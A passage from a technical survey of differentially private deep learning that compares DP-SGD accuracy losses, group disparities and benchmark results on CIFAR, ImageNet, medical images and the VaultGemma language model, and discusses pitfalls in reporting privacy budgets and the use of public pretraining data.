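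To estimate this effect, he considered 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulations, and each of these that the model fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to the error. With ten classes, the best possible error is 15%, and a learner that fits none of these examples has an error about 7 points higher. Combined with the DP limits above, his figures imply that DP training must add at least 5.8 points of error at ε = 1 and 2.1 at ε = 2. The bound falls to 0.4 points at ε = 3 and is practically zero at ε = 8.

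These numbers depend on an assumed distribution and on labels that nothing else in the data helps to predict, but they suggest that rare examples explain little of the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. Feldman also proved that average memorization equals the gap between training and test accuracy, apart from a negligible correction. An ordinary network with nearly 100% training accuracy and 95% test accuracy has therefore memorized only about 5% of its labels. Losing all of that memorization would probably lower accuracy by much less than the 14 points between De and colleagues' best result and ordinary training.

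### Uneven losses across groups

Average accuracy can hide a large drop for a small group. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) reduced the number of 8s in a set of handwritten digits to 500, leaving about 6,000 of each other digit. They then trained a network with clipping alone, with noise alone, and with both (ε = 6.23).

| Training | Accuracy on the rare 8s |
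|---|---|
| No clipping, no noise | 97% |
| Clipping only | 93% |
| Noise only | 93% |
| Both | 77% |

Accuracy on the 2s, a digit with plenty of examples, fell only from 99% to 98%. Clipping and noise did far more harm together than the two separate losses of four points would suggest. The gradients of the 8s are long because the network keeps misclassifying them, and they are long enough to overcome the noise until clipping shortens them. A batch of 256 contains two or three 8s, so after clipping to C = 1 their combined gradient is at most about 2.3 long, while a common digit can contribute about 28. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 in every direction, so it affects the 8s much more.

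Training for longer did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but raised ε, because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov kept σ fixed. Their batches were small by later standards, and a run tuned like De and colleagues' might classify the 8s more accurately.

The pattern also appeared outside this artificial test. When a classifier was trained to tell men from women on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, DP-SGD lowered its accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. On photographs of plants and animals, DP-SGD nearly matched ordinary training for the large classes but did much worse on the small ones. Class size wasn't the only factor, since DP-SGD also did well on reptiles, a fairly small class.

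*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) supports this with a theoretical model of how clipping and noise affect training. In the model, DP-SGD suppresses memorization of class-specific features, which raises test error most on rare kinds of data. Experiments confirmed the predicted training behaviour and the effect on test error. Anyone running DP-SGD on unbalanced data should therefore report accuracy for each class or group as well as the average.

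### Finding the cause of a loss

When a private run does badly, three experiments usually locate the problem.

The first test is to train with clipping but no noise, keeping the private run's network, batch size, learning rate η and number of steps. If accuracy is already poor, a larger privacy budget won't help much. A higher learning rate is the easiest fix to try first, followed by better normalization and more steps. If accuracy is still poor, the next test is to raise the clipping threshold C until clipping rarely changes a gradient, adjusting η so that the steps don't simply become longer. An improvement then indicates clipping bias.

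The next step is to add the noise back and change nothing else. If accuracy drops sharply, the noise is the problem at these settings. A lower learning rate, larger batches, altered copies of each example or weight averaging may fix it. If none of them is enough, the remaining options are more data or a larger ε. Comparing accuracy by class at this stage shows whether the drop is general or mainly affects rare examples.

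The final test varies the number of steps, T, and uses the accountant to find the σ that keeps ε fixed for each T. If accuracy is still rising at the largest T, the run was too short. If it peaks and then falls, the T at the peak is the best compromise for that batch size. Retuning η for each T, as De and colleagues did, is worthwhile because the best learning rate changes with the noise.

The accuracy loss attributed to clipping and to noise depends on which is added first. In the experiment with the 8s, adding clipping first would attribute 4 points to clipping and 16 to noise, and adding noise first would reverse those figures. A fourth run, with noise but no clipping, reveals such an interaction between the two.

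Runs without noise or without clipping have no privacy guarantee, so their results and models cannot be safely released. Fully private runs also use more of the privacy budget each time someone trains on the same data to pick the best result. Neither De and colleagues nor Tramèr and Boneh included this in their reported ε. Tramèr and Boneh note that private methods for choosing settings exist and add little to ε, but that a full account is hard because earlier work on the same data also influenced the choice of network and the range of settings. For a sensitive dataset, the safest approach is to do most of the tuning on similar public data and save the private data for a few final runs.

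## Judging the accuracy reported on CIFAR-10 and harder tasks

At ε = 8, published test accuracies for private training on CIFAR-10 range from 63% to 99%. *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes* (Tang, Panda and colleagues, 2023) includes both figures in its comparisons. The highest scores come from networks pretrained on huge collections of public images, so they are weak evidence of how well private training works by itself. The table below excludes them and lists results that used few or no outside images.

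Papernot and colleagues used a bounded activation function because DP-SGD had made the values inside the network explode. Klause and colleagues added an extra normalization layer after each residual block. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) describes both changes. Hölzl and colleagues used equivariant networks, which have symmetries such as rotation built into their layers.

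| Year | Work | Network | Outside images | ε | Test accuracy | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Abadi and colleagues | small convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 2, 4, 8 | 67%, 70%, 73% | 80% |
| 2020 | Papernot and colleagues | small convolutional | none | 7.53 | 66.2% | – |
| 2020 | Tramèr and Boneh | convolutional, on wavelet features | none | 3 | 69.3% | 73.8% |
| 2022 | Klause and colleagues, first version | residual | none | 7.5 | about 72% | – |
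| 2022 | De and colleagues | Wide-ResNet, 40 layers | none | 1, 8 | 56.4%, 81.4% | above 95% |
| 2022 | Klause and colleagues, later version | residual | none | 8 | 82.5% | – |
| 2023 | Hölzl and colleagues | equivariant | none | 1, 8 | 60.6%, 81.6% | – |
| 2023 | Tang and colleagues | Wide-ResNet, 16 layers | computer-made random patterns | 1, 8 | 72.3%, 85.3% | 91.7% |

The 2016 result looks better than the 2020 one at a similar ε because Abadi and colleagues took their convolutional layers from a network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs in 100 other classes. De and colleagues' 2022 private network was more accurate than the 2016 one, even though it fell about 14 points short of ordinary training and the 2016 network fell only 7 short. The gap grew only because De and colleagues used a much better ordinary network for comparison.

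The largest jump came in 2022. DeepMind (2022), where De and colleagues worked, put it at about 10% over earlier work without additional data.

Tang and colleagues appear to have the best result without outside data, at 85.3%, and Mokhtari and colleagues also treat Tang's method as the state of the art in that category. At ε = 1, a 40-layer version of the network raises accuracy by 0.8 points, to about 73.2%. Among runs that start from random weights, the highest accuracies are 82.5% at ε = 8, from Klause and colleagues, and 64.4% at ε = 1, from Zhang and Xie, who froze most of the weights partway through training.

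Zhang and Xie took the other methods' figures from other papers, and they call the comparison contextual because the networks, optimizers, accountants and data assumptions differ. The lead of random subsets over ordinary DP-SGD in that comparison may therefore come from a different network rather than from freezing weights.

### Features learned from random images

Tang and colleagues' method, DP-RandP, begins with StyleGAN, a network normally trained to generate realistic pictures from random numbers. They left it untrained, with random weights, so it produces abstract patterns of colour and shape.

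A classifier network then learns from these patterns without labels. It receives two altered copies of each pattern, such as different crops, and training makes their features more similar while spreading the features of different patterns apart. This teaches the network to detect shapes and textures that remain after cropping and similar changes, which is also useful for photographs.

Private training on CIFAR-10 then runs in two stages. For the first 96 steps, DP-SGD trains only the last layer, so the noise can't damage the features below it. For the remaining steps (779 at ε = 1), it trains the whole network. The table shows what each part adds on the 16-layer network.

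| Start and order of training | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | Clipping but no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, all layers at once | 56.8% | 79.5% | 88.9% |
| Random images first, then all layers at once | 69.0% | 84.5% | 91.7% |
| Random images first, then the last layer, then all layers | 72.3% | 85.3% | 91.7% |

The total gain is 15.5 points at ε = 1 but only 2.8 without noise. This fits the earlier finding that private training runs out of useful steps before it has learned good features.

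Training only the last layer works well when the privacy budget is very small. It reached 57.1% accuracy at ε = 0.1, about what De and colleagues got from the same network at ε = 1. But the features never adapt to photographs, so accuracy reaches only 74.1% even without noise.

Accuracy also depends on the kind of pattern. In a test that trained only the last layer of a smaller network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, the best StyleGAN patterns gave 67.8%, while pictures of overlapping random shapes gave about 59%. Learning from the patterns took 16 hours, but the resulting network can be reused for many private runs.

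Whether DP-RandP counts as training from scratch depends on what the term is meant to exclude. The patterns were made without anyone's data, so they don't weaken the privacy guarantee, and ε covers every real image the network learned from. Tang and colleagues give a weaker reason, that the patterns look so different from natural images. Like the fixed wavelets of Tramèr and Boneh, the patterns bring in knowledge about images but no data about people.

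On the other hand, private training doesn't start from random weights, and earlier researchers had tested patterns on real images to find which work best. Bao and Bindschaedler therefore list the method under fine-tuning, with "random process data" as the pre-training set. It seems fairest to count DP-RandP's result as one without public data, but not as from-scratch. A new optimizer that starts from random weights should be compared with the first row of the table above, and one that starts from DP-RandP's features with the other two rows.

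### Where the gap grows

CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 and the same image size, but ten times as many classes. Tang and colleagues ran both methods on it with the 16-layer network:

| Method | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | Clipping but no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| De and colleagues' method | 30.7% | 44.2% | 66.7% |
| DP-RandP | 43.3% | 55.0% | 71.7% |

At ε = 8, noise lowers DP-RandP's accuracy by 16.7 points on CIFAR-100, compared with 6.4 on CIFAR-10. Tang and colleagues suggest that noise is more likely to push an image across a class boundary when there are many classes. CIFAR-100 also has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so each class contributes a much weaker signal against the same noise. Tuning may explain some of the gap, since Tang and colleagues reused most of their CIFAR-10 settings.

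ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. Ordinary training of a standard 50-layer network reaches about 76%. These are the private results at ε = 8:

| Year | Work | Outside images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | De and colleagues | none | 32.4% |
| 2022 | Sander and colleagues | none | 39.2% |
| 2023 | Tang and colleagues | computer-made patterns | 39.4% |
| 2025 | Hudişteanu and colleagues | none | 38.1% |

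The last row comes from *DP-MicroAdam* (Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers, 2025), which introduced a private version of Adam that updates only the weights with the largest accumulated gradients at each step. Private training's accuracy has hardly changed since 2022 and is still only about half that of ordinary training. At ε = 1, Tang and colleagues got 26.5%.

They reached 39.4% without training a whole network on ImageNet. They started with a vision transformer already trained on patterns drawn by small computer programs, and used DP-SGD only to train a linear classifier on its features. Features from the final layer alone gave about 33%. Using features from all 12 blocks, and subtracting a noisy estimate of their average, added the other six points.

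This made the classifier 48 times as large, with about 37 million weights instead of 768,000, so the noise vector became about seven times as long. Accuracy still rose, which is more evidence that the number of weights is a poor predictor of how much the noise lowers accuracy. The run took less than 10 hours on one GPU, whereas Sander and colleagues needed 32 GPUs for four days.

### Medical images without outside data

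For the two medical collections described earlier, Mokhtari and colleagues give scores with and without privacy. All figures are AUC, so guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Retinas, ε = 1 | Retinas, ε = 8 | Retinas, no privacy | X-rays, ε = 1 | X-rays, ε = 8 | X-rays, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, on wavelet features | 59.8% | 62.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 78.3% | 78.9% |
| Convolutional, on wavelet features | 63.7% | 67.4% | 69.3% | 78.2% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
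| Linear, on features from random images | 61.6% | 64.0% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Wide-ResNet from random weights | 55.5% | 57.7% | 62.0% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 87.3% |

On the chest X-rays, the Wide-ResNet has the best score without privacy, 87.3%, but loses 8.6 points when trained privately at ε = 8. The wavelet models seem to lose a point or less. A hospital that chose private training would be giving up the Wide-ResNet's 87.3%, so its loss would be closer to 8 points than to 1.

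The retinal scores are harder to interpret. Without privacy, the Wide-ResNet reaches only 62.0%, but it reaches 83.6% if it is first trained on ImageNet. Most of its weakness therefore doesn't come from noise. It may need more than 35,000 images or more than 20 epochs of training.

DP-RandP's lead on CIFAR-10 also doesn't hold on every task. With a linear classifier, features from random images beat wavelets by 1.4 to 1.8 points on the retinal images but trailed them by 0.6 to 1.1 points on the X-rays.

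Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, got much worse results when training from scratch. They trained a modern convolutional network with 49.5 million weights on five collections of chest X-rays, and it scored between 50% and 57% at every privacy budget. It scored 52.9% on CheXpert, the collection on which Mokhtari and colleagues got 77% to 78% at ε = 1. The two groups didn't predict exactly the same findings, but that can hardly explain a difference of 24 points.

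More likely, the network trained badly from random weights under any conditions. Without privacy, it averaged only 63.9% over the five collections, and on the smallest, with 12,000 training images, it scored 51.5%, which is practically guessing. The average drop of about 12 points at ε = 1 is therefore weak evidence of how privacy affects accuracy, because a model that starts at 64% can lose only 14 points before it reaches the 50% expected from guessing. The results are better evidence against training this network from scratch.

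Accuracy has a similar problem on DermaMNIST, a small collection of skin images. Tang and colleagues report 69.0% for DP-SGD and 71.8% for DP-RandP at ε = 1, against 77% to 79% without noise. About two-thirds of the images belong to one class, so a program that always chose that class would score 67%. The small gap between the private and noiseless results therefore understates the harm from noise.

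### Language models trained privately from the start

Private pre-training protects the text a language model first learns from, not just a smaller set used later. In *VaultGemma* (2025), Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues at Google describe a model with a billion weights trained this way on the text mixture of the earlier Gemma 2 models. They called it the largest open-weight language model trained with DP from the start.

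The run used ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, with 100,000 steps and an expected batch of about 518,000 text sequences, about ten times the number of examples in the whole CIFAR-10 training set. With σ = 0.61 and C = 1, the noise on the averaged gradient had a length of about 0.04, compared with 1.7 in De and colleagues' run at ε = 8, even though the language model has over 100 times as many weights. Such a low σ can give ε = 2 because the training set contains billions of sequences, so any one of them rarely enters a batch.

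To plan the run, they extended an earlier Google paper, *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*. It predicts the training loss from the size of the model, the number of steps and the ratio σ/B. For each combination of model size and ratio, they trained with seven learning rates and fitted a parabola to the final losses to estimate the best rate. They also ran five training lengths and fitted the curve

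L = E + A/T^α,

where L is the loss after T steps, and E, A and α are fitted numbers. The prediction for the full run was within 1% of the actual loss. Several combinations of model size, batch size and steps promised similar losses, so a team short of memory or time has some freedom to choose.

The finished model scored well below a recent ordinary model of the same size:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights |
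|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2% | 49.3% | – |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. The scores support this, but they don't isolate the effect of privacy. Gemma 3 is from a later generation than VaultGemma's data and training recipe, so some of the gap between the two models comes from other improvements. A non-private model with VaultGemma's data, network and computing budget would be a better reference. The largest loss is on factual questions, which is plausible because a fact that appears in only a few texts is hard to learn without memorizing those texts.

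In return, VaultGemma showed no detectable memorization. The team gave the model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of about a million training passages and checked whether it produced the next 50, exactly or with up to 10% of them changed. Every ordinary Gemma model they tested reproduced some passages.

The guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a whole document or a person. A long document can fill several sequences, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. For someone whose text appears in seven sequences, the general rule for groups gives a weaker guarantee, ε = 14 with a larger δ.

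### What the ε covers

Two accuracies can be compared only if their privacy guarantees are comparable. Mokhtari and colleagues ask whether 90% at ε = 1 is better or worse than 95% at ε = 2. The question has no good answer, so they propose that everyone report results at ε = 1, 3, 5 and 8. For δ they suggest the largest power of ten no greater than 1/N, which is 10⁻⁵ for CIFAR-10 and 10⁻⁷ for ImageNet. The ImageNet results above used about 8 × 10⁻⁷, but this matters little, because by the formula given earlier ε = 8 would become roughly 8.5 at δ = 10⁻⁷.

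The neighbouring relation matters more. Reading the wrong definition into a paper amounts to halving or doubling its ε, and De and colleagues' accuracy falls by eight points between ε = 8 and ε = 4. (VaultGemma's ε uses a third version, in which a blank replaces one example. The sensitivity is then C, as it is for adding and removing.)

A tighter accountant can also make an old method look better by allowing less noise at the same ε. At ε = 8, Tang and colleagues needed σ = 2.6, while De and colleagues used about 3.0 in a nearly identical run. The lower noise explains little of DP-RandP's advantage, at least at ε = 1, where starting from random images still gained 12.5 points in a comparison with the same σ. But it could explain all of a one-point improvement claimed for another method.

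Some papers protect only part of each example. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, which would beat DP-RandP by more than ten points. Its method treats the labels as public and protects only the images, so its guarantee is weaker than DP-SGD's.

The proof also has a gap. The method randomizes the class probabilities that the network outputs, then computes gradients from them without clipping or adding noise. Rao and colleagues argue that the gradient computation is post-processing and therefore loses no privacy. But that computation also uses the image. In a network with a single layer, the gradient for one image is the image multiplied by a different number for each class. An update on a batch of one image would therefore reveal that image apart from its overall brightness,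 however random the probabilities were. The 83.0% accuracy is not a valid result at ε = 1 unless someone finds another proof.

Errors like this are easy to make, and test accuracy can't reveal them. Mokhtari and colleagues run a public leaderboard where every result counts as unverified until someone else reproduces it and checks the privacy proof.

### Which data came from outside

Mokhtari and colleagues sort results into four categories by the public data used: none, ImageNet, LAION-2B (about two billion captioned images from the web), and any data. Without such categories, "state of the art" means little. For example, *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings* (2025) reports 97.0% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, slightly above the previous best of 96.6%. Both methods rely on networks trained on other images, so neither result is comparable to DP-RandP's 85.3%.

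The outside data can come from the benchmark itself. One experiment in *Differentially Private Model Merging* (2026) starts with ordinary training on half of CIFAR-10's training images, then continues with DP-SGD on the other half. The privacy guarantee covers only the second half. This setup reasonably models a company with some unprotected data, but the result would be misleading in a table of scores for models trained from scratch.

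Even a small share of public data helps. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier method that treated 4% of CIFAR-10 as public and reached 72.1% accuracy at ε = 1 with the same 16-layer network, almost the same accuracy as DP-RandP reached with random patterns.

For the last category, Mokhtari and colleagues also recommend reporting the public model's accuracy with no private training (ε = 0). If that is higher than the accuracy after private training, the private data added nothing.

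### Weak baselines

A new method can appear to beat DP-SGD because its authors tuned DP-SGD badly. The CIFAR-10 results of Hudişteanu and colleagues show how large this effect can be. They compared their optimizer with DP-SGD on the 16-layer Wide-ResNet, which De and colleagues had also used:

| ε | DP-MicroAdam | DP-SGD in the same paper | DP-SGD by De and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.5% | 52.4% | 64.9% |
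| 4 | 62.2% | 62.0% | 71.9% |
| 6 | 67.9% | 67.2% | 77.0% |
| 8 | 71.4% | 71.0% | 79.5% |

The new optimizer beats its baseline by less than a percentage point at three privacy budgets, but that baseline is 8 to 13 points below what DP-SGD can achieve on this network. The improvement may or may not persist with better training. On ImageNet, Hudişteanu and colleagues say they outperform DP-SGD because their 38.1% beats De and colleagues' 32.4%. However, they also mention Sander and colleagues' higher result of 39.2%, which was achieved with DP-SGD.

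The stronger argument for DP-MicroAdam is that it needs less tuning. It got these results with Adam's default settings and a fixed clipping norm, and its ImageNet run used a smaller network and far less tuning than Sander and colleagues' run. On sensitive data, where each extra run uses privacy budget, an optimizer that works well the first time may be more useful than one that does better only after a long search. Showing this would require comparing the two optimizers after the same small number of trial runs.

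Some papers also report accuracy on validation images, which researchers use to choose settings, while others report it on test images. On DermaMNIST at ε = 4, DP-RandP scored 74.8% on validation images and 73.7% on test images. This 1.1-point difference is larger than the gains many new methods report.

Wei and colleagues avoided several of these problems by testing twelve private training algorithms on the same four networks and four image datasets. Such comparisons are more useful than tables assembled from separate papers, like the one at the start of this section.

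### Lucky runs and the cost of tuning

DP-SGD adds its own randomness to the randomness of ordinary training, so accuracy varies more between repeated runs. Given the spread De and colleagues saw before averaging the weights, the best of five runs would be about one percentage point above the mean accuracy just by luck.

Bao and Bindschaedler retested 11 recent techniques to check whether the published gains were real. Their results were consistent with the original papers for all 11, but only 7 fully delivered the claimed improvements when the dataset or network changed. The papers on the weaker techniques tended to report a single run, test few tasks or omit experiments on each part of the method.

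They recommend a paired t-test, which compares the new method and the baseline over matched runs to check whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain. They combine it with Cohen's d, which divides that difference by the spread between runs. Someone with too little computing power for many runs can at least report the average and standard deviation of three to five runs.

Choosing the best of many runs causes some privacy loss even when a researcher publishes only that run. If one unusual X-ray determines which of two learning rates gives the better model, the published choice reveals something about that X-ray.

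Under the accounting formula, sixteen runs with the same settings reveal about as much as one run with 16 times as many steps, so keeping the total at ε = 8 would require four times as much noise in each run. Each run alone would then have an ε of about 1.8. De and colleagues reached 65.9% accuracy at ε = 2, compared with 81.4% at ε = 8, so counting every run in the search toward the total could lower accuracy by 15 points or more.

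This estimate is pessimistic because it would hold even if the researcher published all 16 models. Publishing only the best one reveals less, and the private selection methods that Tramèr and Boneh mention take advantage of this. Ignoring the privacy loss harms nobody on CIFAR-10, because its images are public. But it means the benchmark scores measure how well DP-SGD does when the right settings are already known. A hospital training on its own records for the first time should expect lower accuracy at the same total ε.

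## Starting from a model trained on public data

The most accurate private models start from a network trained without clipping or noise on a large public dataset such as ImageNet. The user replaces the network's last layer, which turns features into classes, with a new one for the private task, then runs DP-SGD on the private data. DP-SGD can update every weight (full fine-tuning) or only the new last layer.

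*Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) notes that the public data may come from a different distribution than the private data and may even lack labels. ε covers only the private stage. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Differentially Private Model Training with Public Data*, call this guarantee semi-DP. The procedure is differentially private for the private examples, whatever the public examples are, but guarantees no privacy for the public examples.

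### Why the noise does less damage

Pre-training helps private training far more than it helps ordinary training. *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* (Ganesh, Haghifam and colleagues, 2023) cites results for writing descriptions of table entries, scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written text. Starting from the pre-trained language model GPT-2 raised the score from 65.7 to 69.5 without privacy, and from 24.3 to 63.2 with private training at ε = 8.

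This is partly because a pre-trained network needs fewer private steps. In a speech recognition experiment by Ganesh and colleagues, the model trained from scratch took 20,000 private steps and the pre-trained one took 1,000, both at ε = 9.8. By the formula given earlier, taking a twentieth of the steps reduces the noise on the averaged gradient by a factor of about 4.5.

Fine-tuning also concentrates the gradients in a few directions, which lowers their effective dimension. Training only the last layer removes most coordinates. In a Wide-ResNet-28-10, the last layer for ten classes has about 6,400 of the network's 36 million weights, so training it alone makes the noise vector about 75 times shorter than training the whole network at the same σ, C and batch size.

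Ganesh and colleagues propose a further reason. They picture the loss as a landscape with many basins of different depths. Training must first reach a good basin and then find its lowest point. With noise, reaching a good basin is the harder part, because the gradient near the start may be small and a few bad steps can lead into the wrong basin.

To test this, they treated 2,000 CIFAR-10 images as public and allowed 200 epochs of ordinary training on them, before or after the private training. Running all 200 epochs beforehand gave the best accuracy. They also tried private training with less noise in either the first epoch or the last. Less noise in the first epoch was better by 2 points at ε = 8, but by only 0.4 at ε = 1, which is within the spread between runs. In the speech experiment, the pre-trained private model ended in the same basin as a model trained on all the data without privacy,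 while the private model trained from scratch ended in another. This fits the hypothesis, though the "public" data in the speech experiment were a tenth of the same collection as the private data.

They also constructed a problem that needs both kinds of data. Estimating an average of d numbers from n examples has a squared error of about 1/n without privacy and, in the worst case, about d/(εn)² + 1/n with it. The problem's first part has p⁴ numbers to estimate, and the second has p numbers, with its error multiplied by p. The second part counts only once the first is nearly right. With p public examples, p² private ones and ε = 1, the errors are roughly:

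| Data used | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Public only | 1/p | 1 |
| Private only | 1 | 1/p |

Training on the public examples and then the private ones makes both errors small. Without the public examples, errors this small would require about p^2.5 private examples, by the same formula.

Public and private data don't always combine this well. For estimating a single average, Lowy and colleagues proved that no method can improve on the worst-case error of the better of two simple options by more than constant and logarithmic factors. The options are to discard the private data or to treat the public data as private. They found similar limits for convex losses. The two results are compatible because the problem built by Ganesh and colleagues has one part suited to public data and another suited to private data. Constant factors can still matter in practice. By giving public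 and private examples different weights, Lowy and colleagues cut the test error of a CIFAR-10 logistic regression by 8 to 9% compared with the simple options.

### Results on everyday photographs

De and colleagues pre-trained a Wide-ResNet-28-10 on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and then fine-tuned it with DP-SGD, using 16 altered copies of each private image. These are the test accuracies:

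| Private data | Weights trained | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | last layer | 93.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | all | 94.7% | 95.4% | 96.1% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | last layer | 70.3% | 73.9% | 76.1% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | all | 67.4% | 74.7% | 79.2% | 81.8% |

Elsewhere the paper gives 94.8% and 96.6% for the first and last entries in the second row. Its best CIFAR-10 result when training from scratch at ε = 1 was 56.8%. Full fine-tuning is more accurate in every case except CIFAR-100 at ε = 1, even though it adds noise to thousands of times as many weights.

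The ImageNet experiment used JFT-4B, Google's internal collection of 4 billion labelled images, as the public data. Exact and near duplicates of ImageNet pictures were removed from JFT-4B, because an image in both collections would have had no protection. Private training of only the last layer of NFNet-F3, a large network, then reached 86.7% accuracy at ε = 8 and 83.8% at ε = 0.5, while ordinary fine-tuning of the same network reached 88.5%. Private training without public images has stayed below 40% on this task.

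Training only the last layer also made that run computationally feasible. The frozen layers always give the same features for an image, so the program can compute them once and store them. The saved computation allowed batches of 262,144 images.

Frozen features can limit such a model's accuracy more than noise does. On Places-365, a collection of images of scenes such as museums and gyms, a classifier on frozen features scored 54.4% at ε = 8 and 54.5% without privacy, so a larger privacy budget would hardly have helped it. Fine-tuning the whole model raised these scores to 55.1% and 57.0%.

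A better public model helped in every fine-tuning experiment by De and colleagues. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a larger network, with 947 million weights. It reached 86.8% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 1 and 88.5% at ε = 8, which is 1.4 points below the same network without privacy.

### Clustering embeddings instead of running DP-SGD

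A frozen network turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Private methods other than DP-SGD can also learn from these embeddings. *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings* uses CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match web images with their captions, to turn each private image into an embedding of 768 numbers.

For each class, the method groups the embeddings with a private clustering algorithm. It then computes each group's size, average and spread, with noise added to all three. These noisy figures define a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, from which the method can draw any number of artificial embeddings. Finally, it trains a two-layer network on them in the ordinary way. This last step is post-processing, so retraining the classifier or trying other designs causes no further privacy loss.

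On CIFAR-10 this gave 96.6% accuracy at ε = 1 and 97.0% at ε = 8. On CIFAR-100 it gave 80.5% at ε = 8, slightly below De and colleagues' result. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting the spread of breast cancer, it reached 93.1% at ε = 10, compared with 91.1% for the best earlier private method and 95.7% without privacy.

The CIFAR-10 comparison doesn't show that clustering beats DP-SGD, because CLIP learned from different data than De and colleagues' network did. De and colleagues mention a later DP-SGD result in which Bu and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet. At ε = 1, it reached 96.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 83.0% on CIFAR-100. The better argument for clustering is that the private part is short and the classifier needs no special training software. The Camelyon17 result is also encouraging, because tissue images look little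 like typical web pictures.

### Medical images

Mokhtari and colleagues tested several models trained on public data as starting points for the retinal images and chest X-rays described earlier. The scores are again AUC, so random guessing gives 50%.

| Starting point | Retinas, ε = 1 | Retinas, ε = 8 | X-rays, ε = 1 | X-rays, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No public data (convolutional network on wavelet features) | 63.7% | 67.4% | 78.2% | 79.7% |
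| Wide-ResNet from ImageNet, last layer | 67.7% | 69.1% | 75.0% | 75.5% |
| Wide-ResNet from ImageNet, all layers | 69.3% | 80.8% | 78.5% | 82.6% |
| Larger CLIP model, two-layer network on its features | 65.5% | 72.3% | 80.6% | 82.3% |

The Wide-ResNet is the design that reaches 94.7% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1. Mokhtari and colleagues contrast that with its 78.5% on X-rays and 71.0% on retinas (69.3% in their table), and conclude that progress on CIFAR-10 does not carry over to medical images. The contrast mixes accuracy with AUC, but a common scale would make it starker. In their own tables, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.57% accuracy has an AUC of 99.75%. (Their text gives 99.75% as an accuracy on CIFAR-10 without any private training, but it is probably an AUC too.)

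Public data can still help when scores are low. On the retinal images at ε = 8, ImageNet pre-training with full fine-tuning gained 13 points over the best model without public data, but on the X-rays at ε = 1 it gained almost nothing.

Private training on X-rays works better when it starts from a stronger public model. Berrada and colleagues pre-trained a network with 72 million weights on ImageNet-21K, which has 14 million images, and fine-tuned it on the same X-ray collection. It reached 86.3% at ε = 1 and 89.2% at ε = 8, against 90.0% without privacy. On another collection of 377,000 X-rays, the scores were 76.4%, 79.5% and 81.1%, respectively. The Wide-ResNet's weak result therefore reflects the limits of that network, which was pre-trained only on tiny pictures, more than the limits of public data in general.

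Berrada and colleagues also compared patient groups by age, sex and race. At ε = 8, the gaps between groups were not systematically larger for the private models than for the non-private ones, although results for the smallest groups varied more. This is reassuring after the experiment with the rare 8s, but it applies to accurate, pre-trained models.

### How public is the public data?

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position: Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, object to calling such models private, because people whose data can be downloaded haven't necessarily agreed to this use. For example, GPT-2 could complete the phone number of a real man, called Peter W. in the paper, because he had once put it in a document that ended up online. Suppose a company fine-tunes GPT-2 on its customers' messages with ε = 0.1, advertises the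 result as privacy-preserving, and the model then prints his number. The guarantee still holds because his number wasn't in the fine-tuning data, but he would probably still object.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model can spread information far beyond where it first appeared, so the harm may not come only from whoever put the data online. They also worry that such cases would reduce public trust in DP where it does protect everyone's data, as in a census.

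Their other main objection is to the benchmarks. All ten CIFAR-10 classes also appear in ImageNet, so fine-tuning an ImageNet model on CIFAR-10 mostly adapts it to smaller pictures of things it can already recognise. When a model is pretrained on JFT and fine-tuned on ImageNet, the "private" dataset is ImageNet, which any researcher can get, and the "public" one is JFT, which is available only inside Google. These results are good news for hospitals if sensitive tasks resemble public web data, but may be misleading if they don't.

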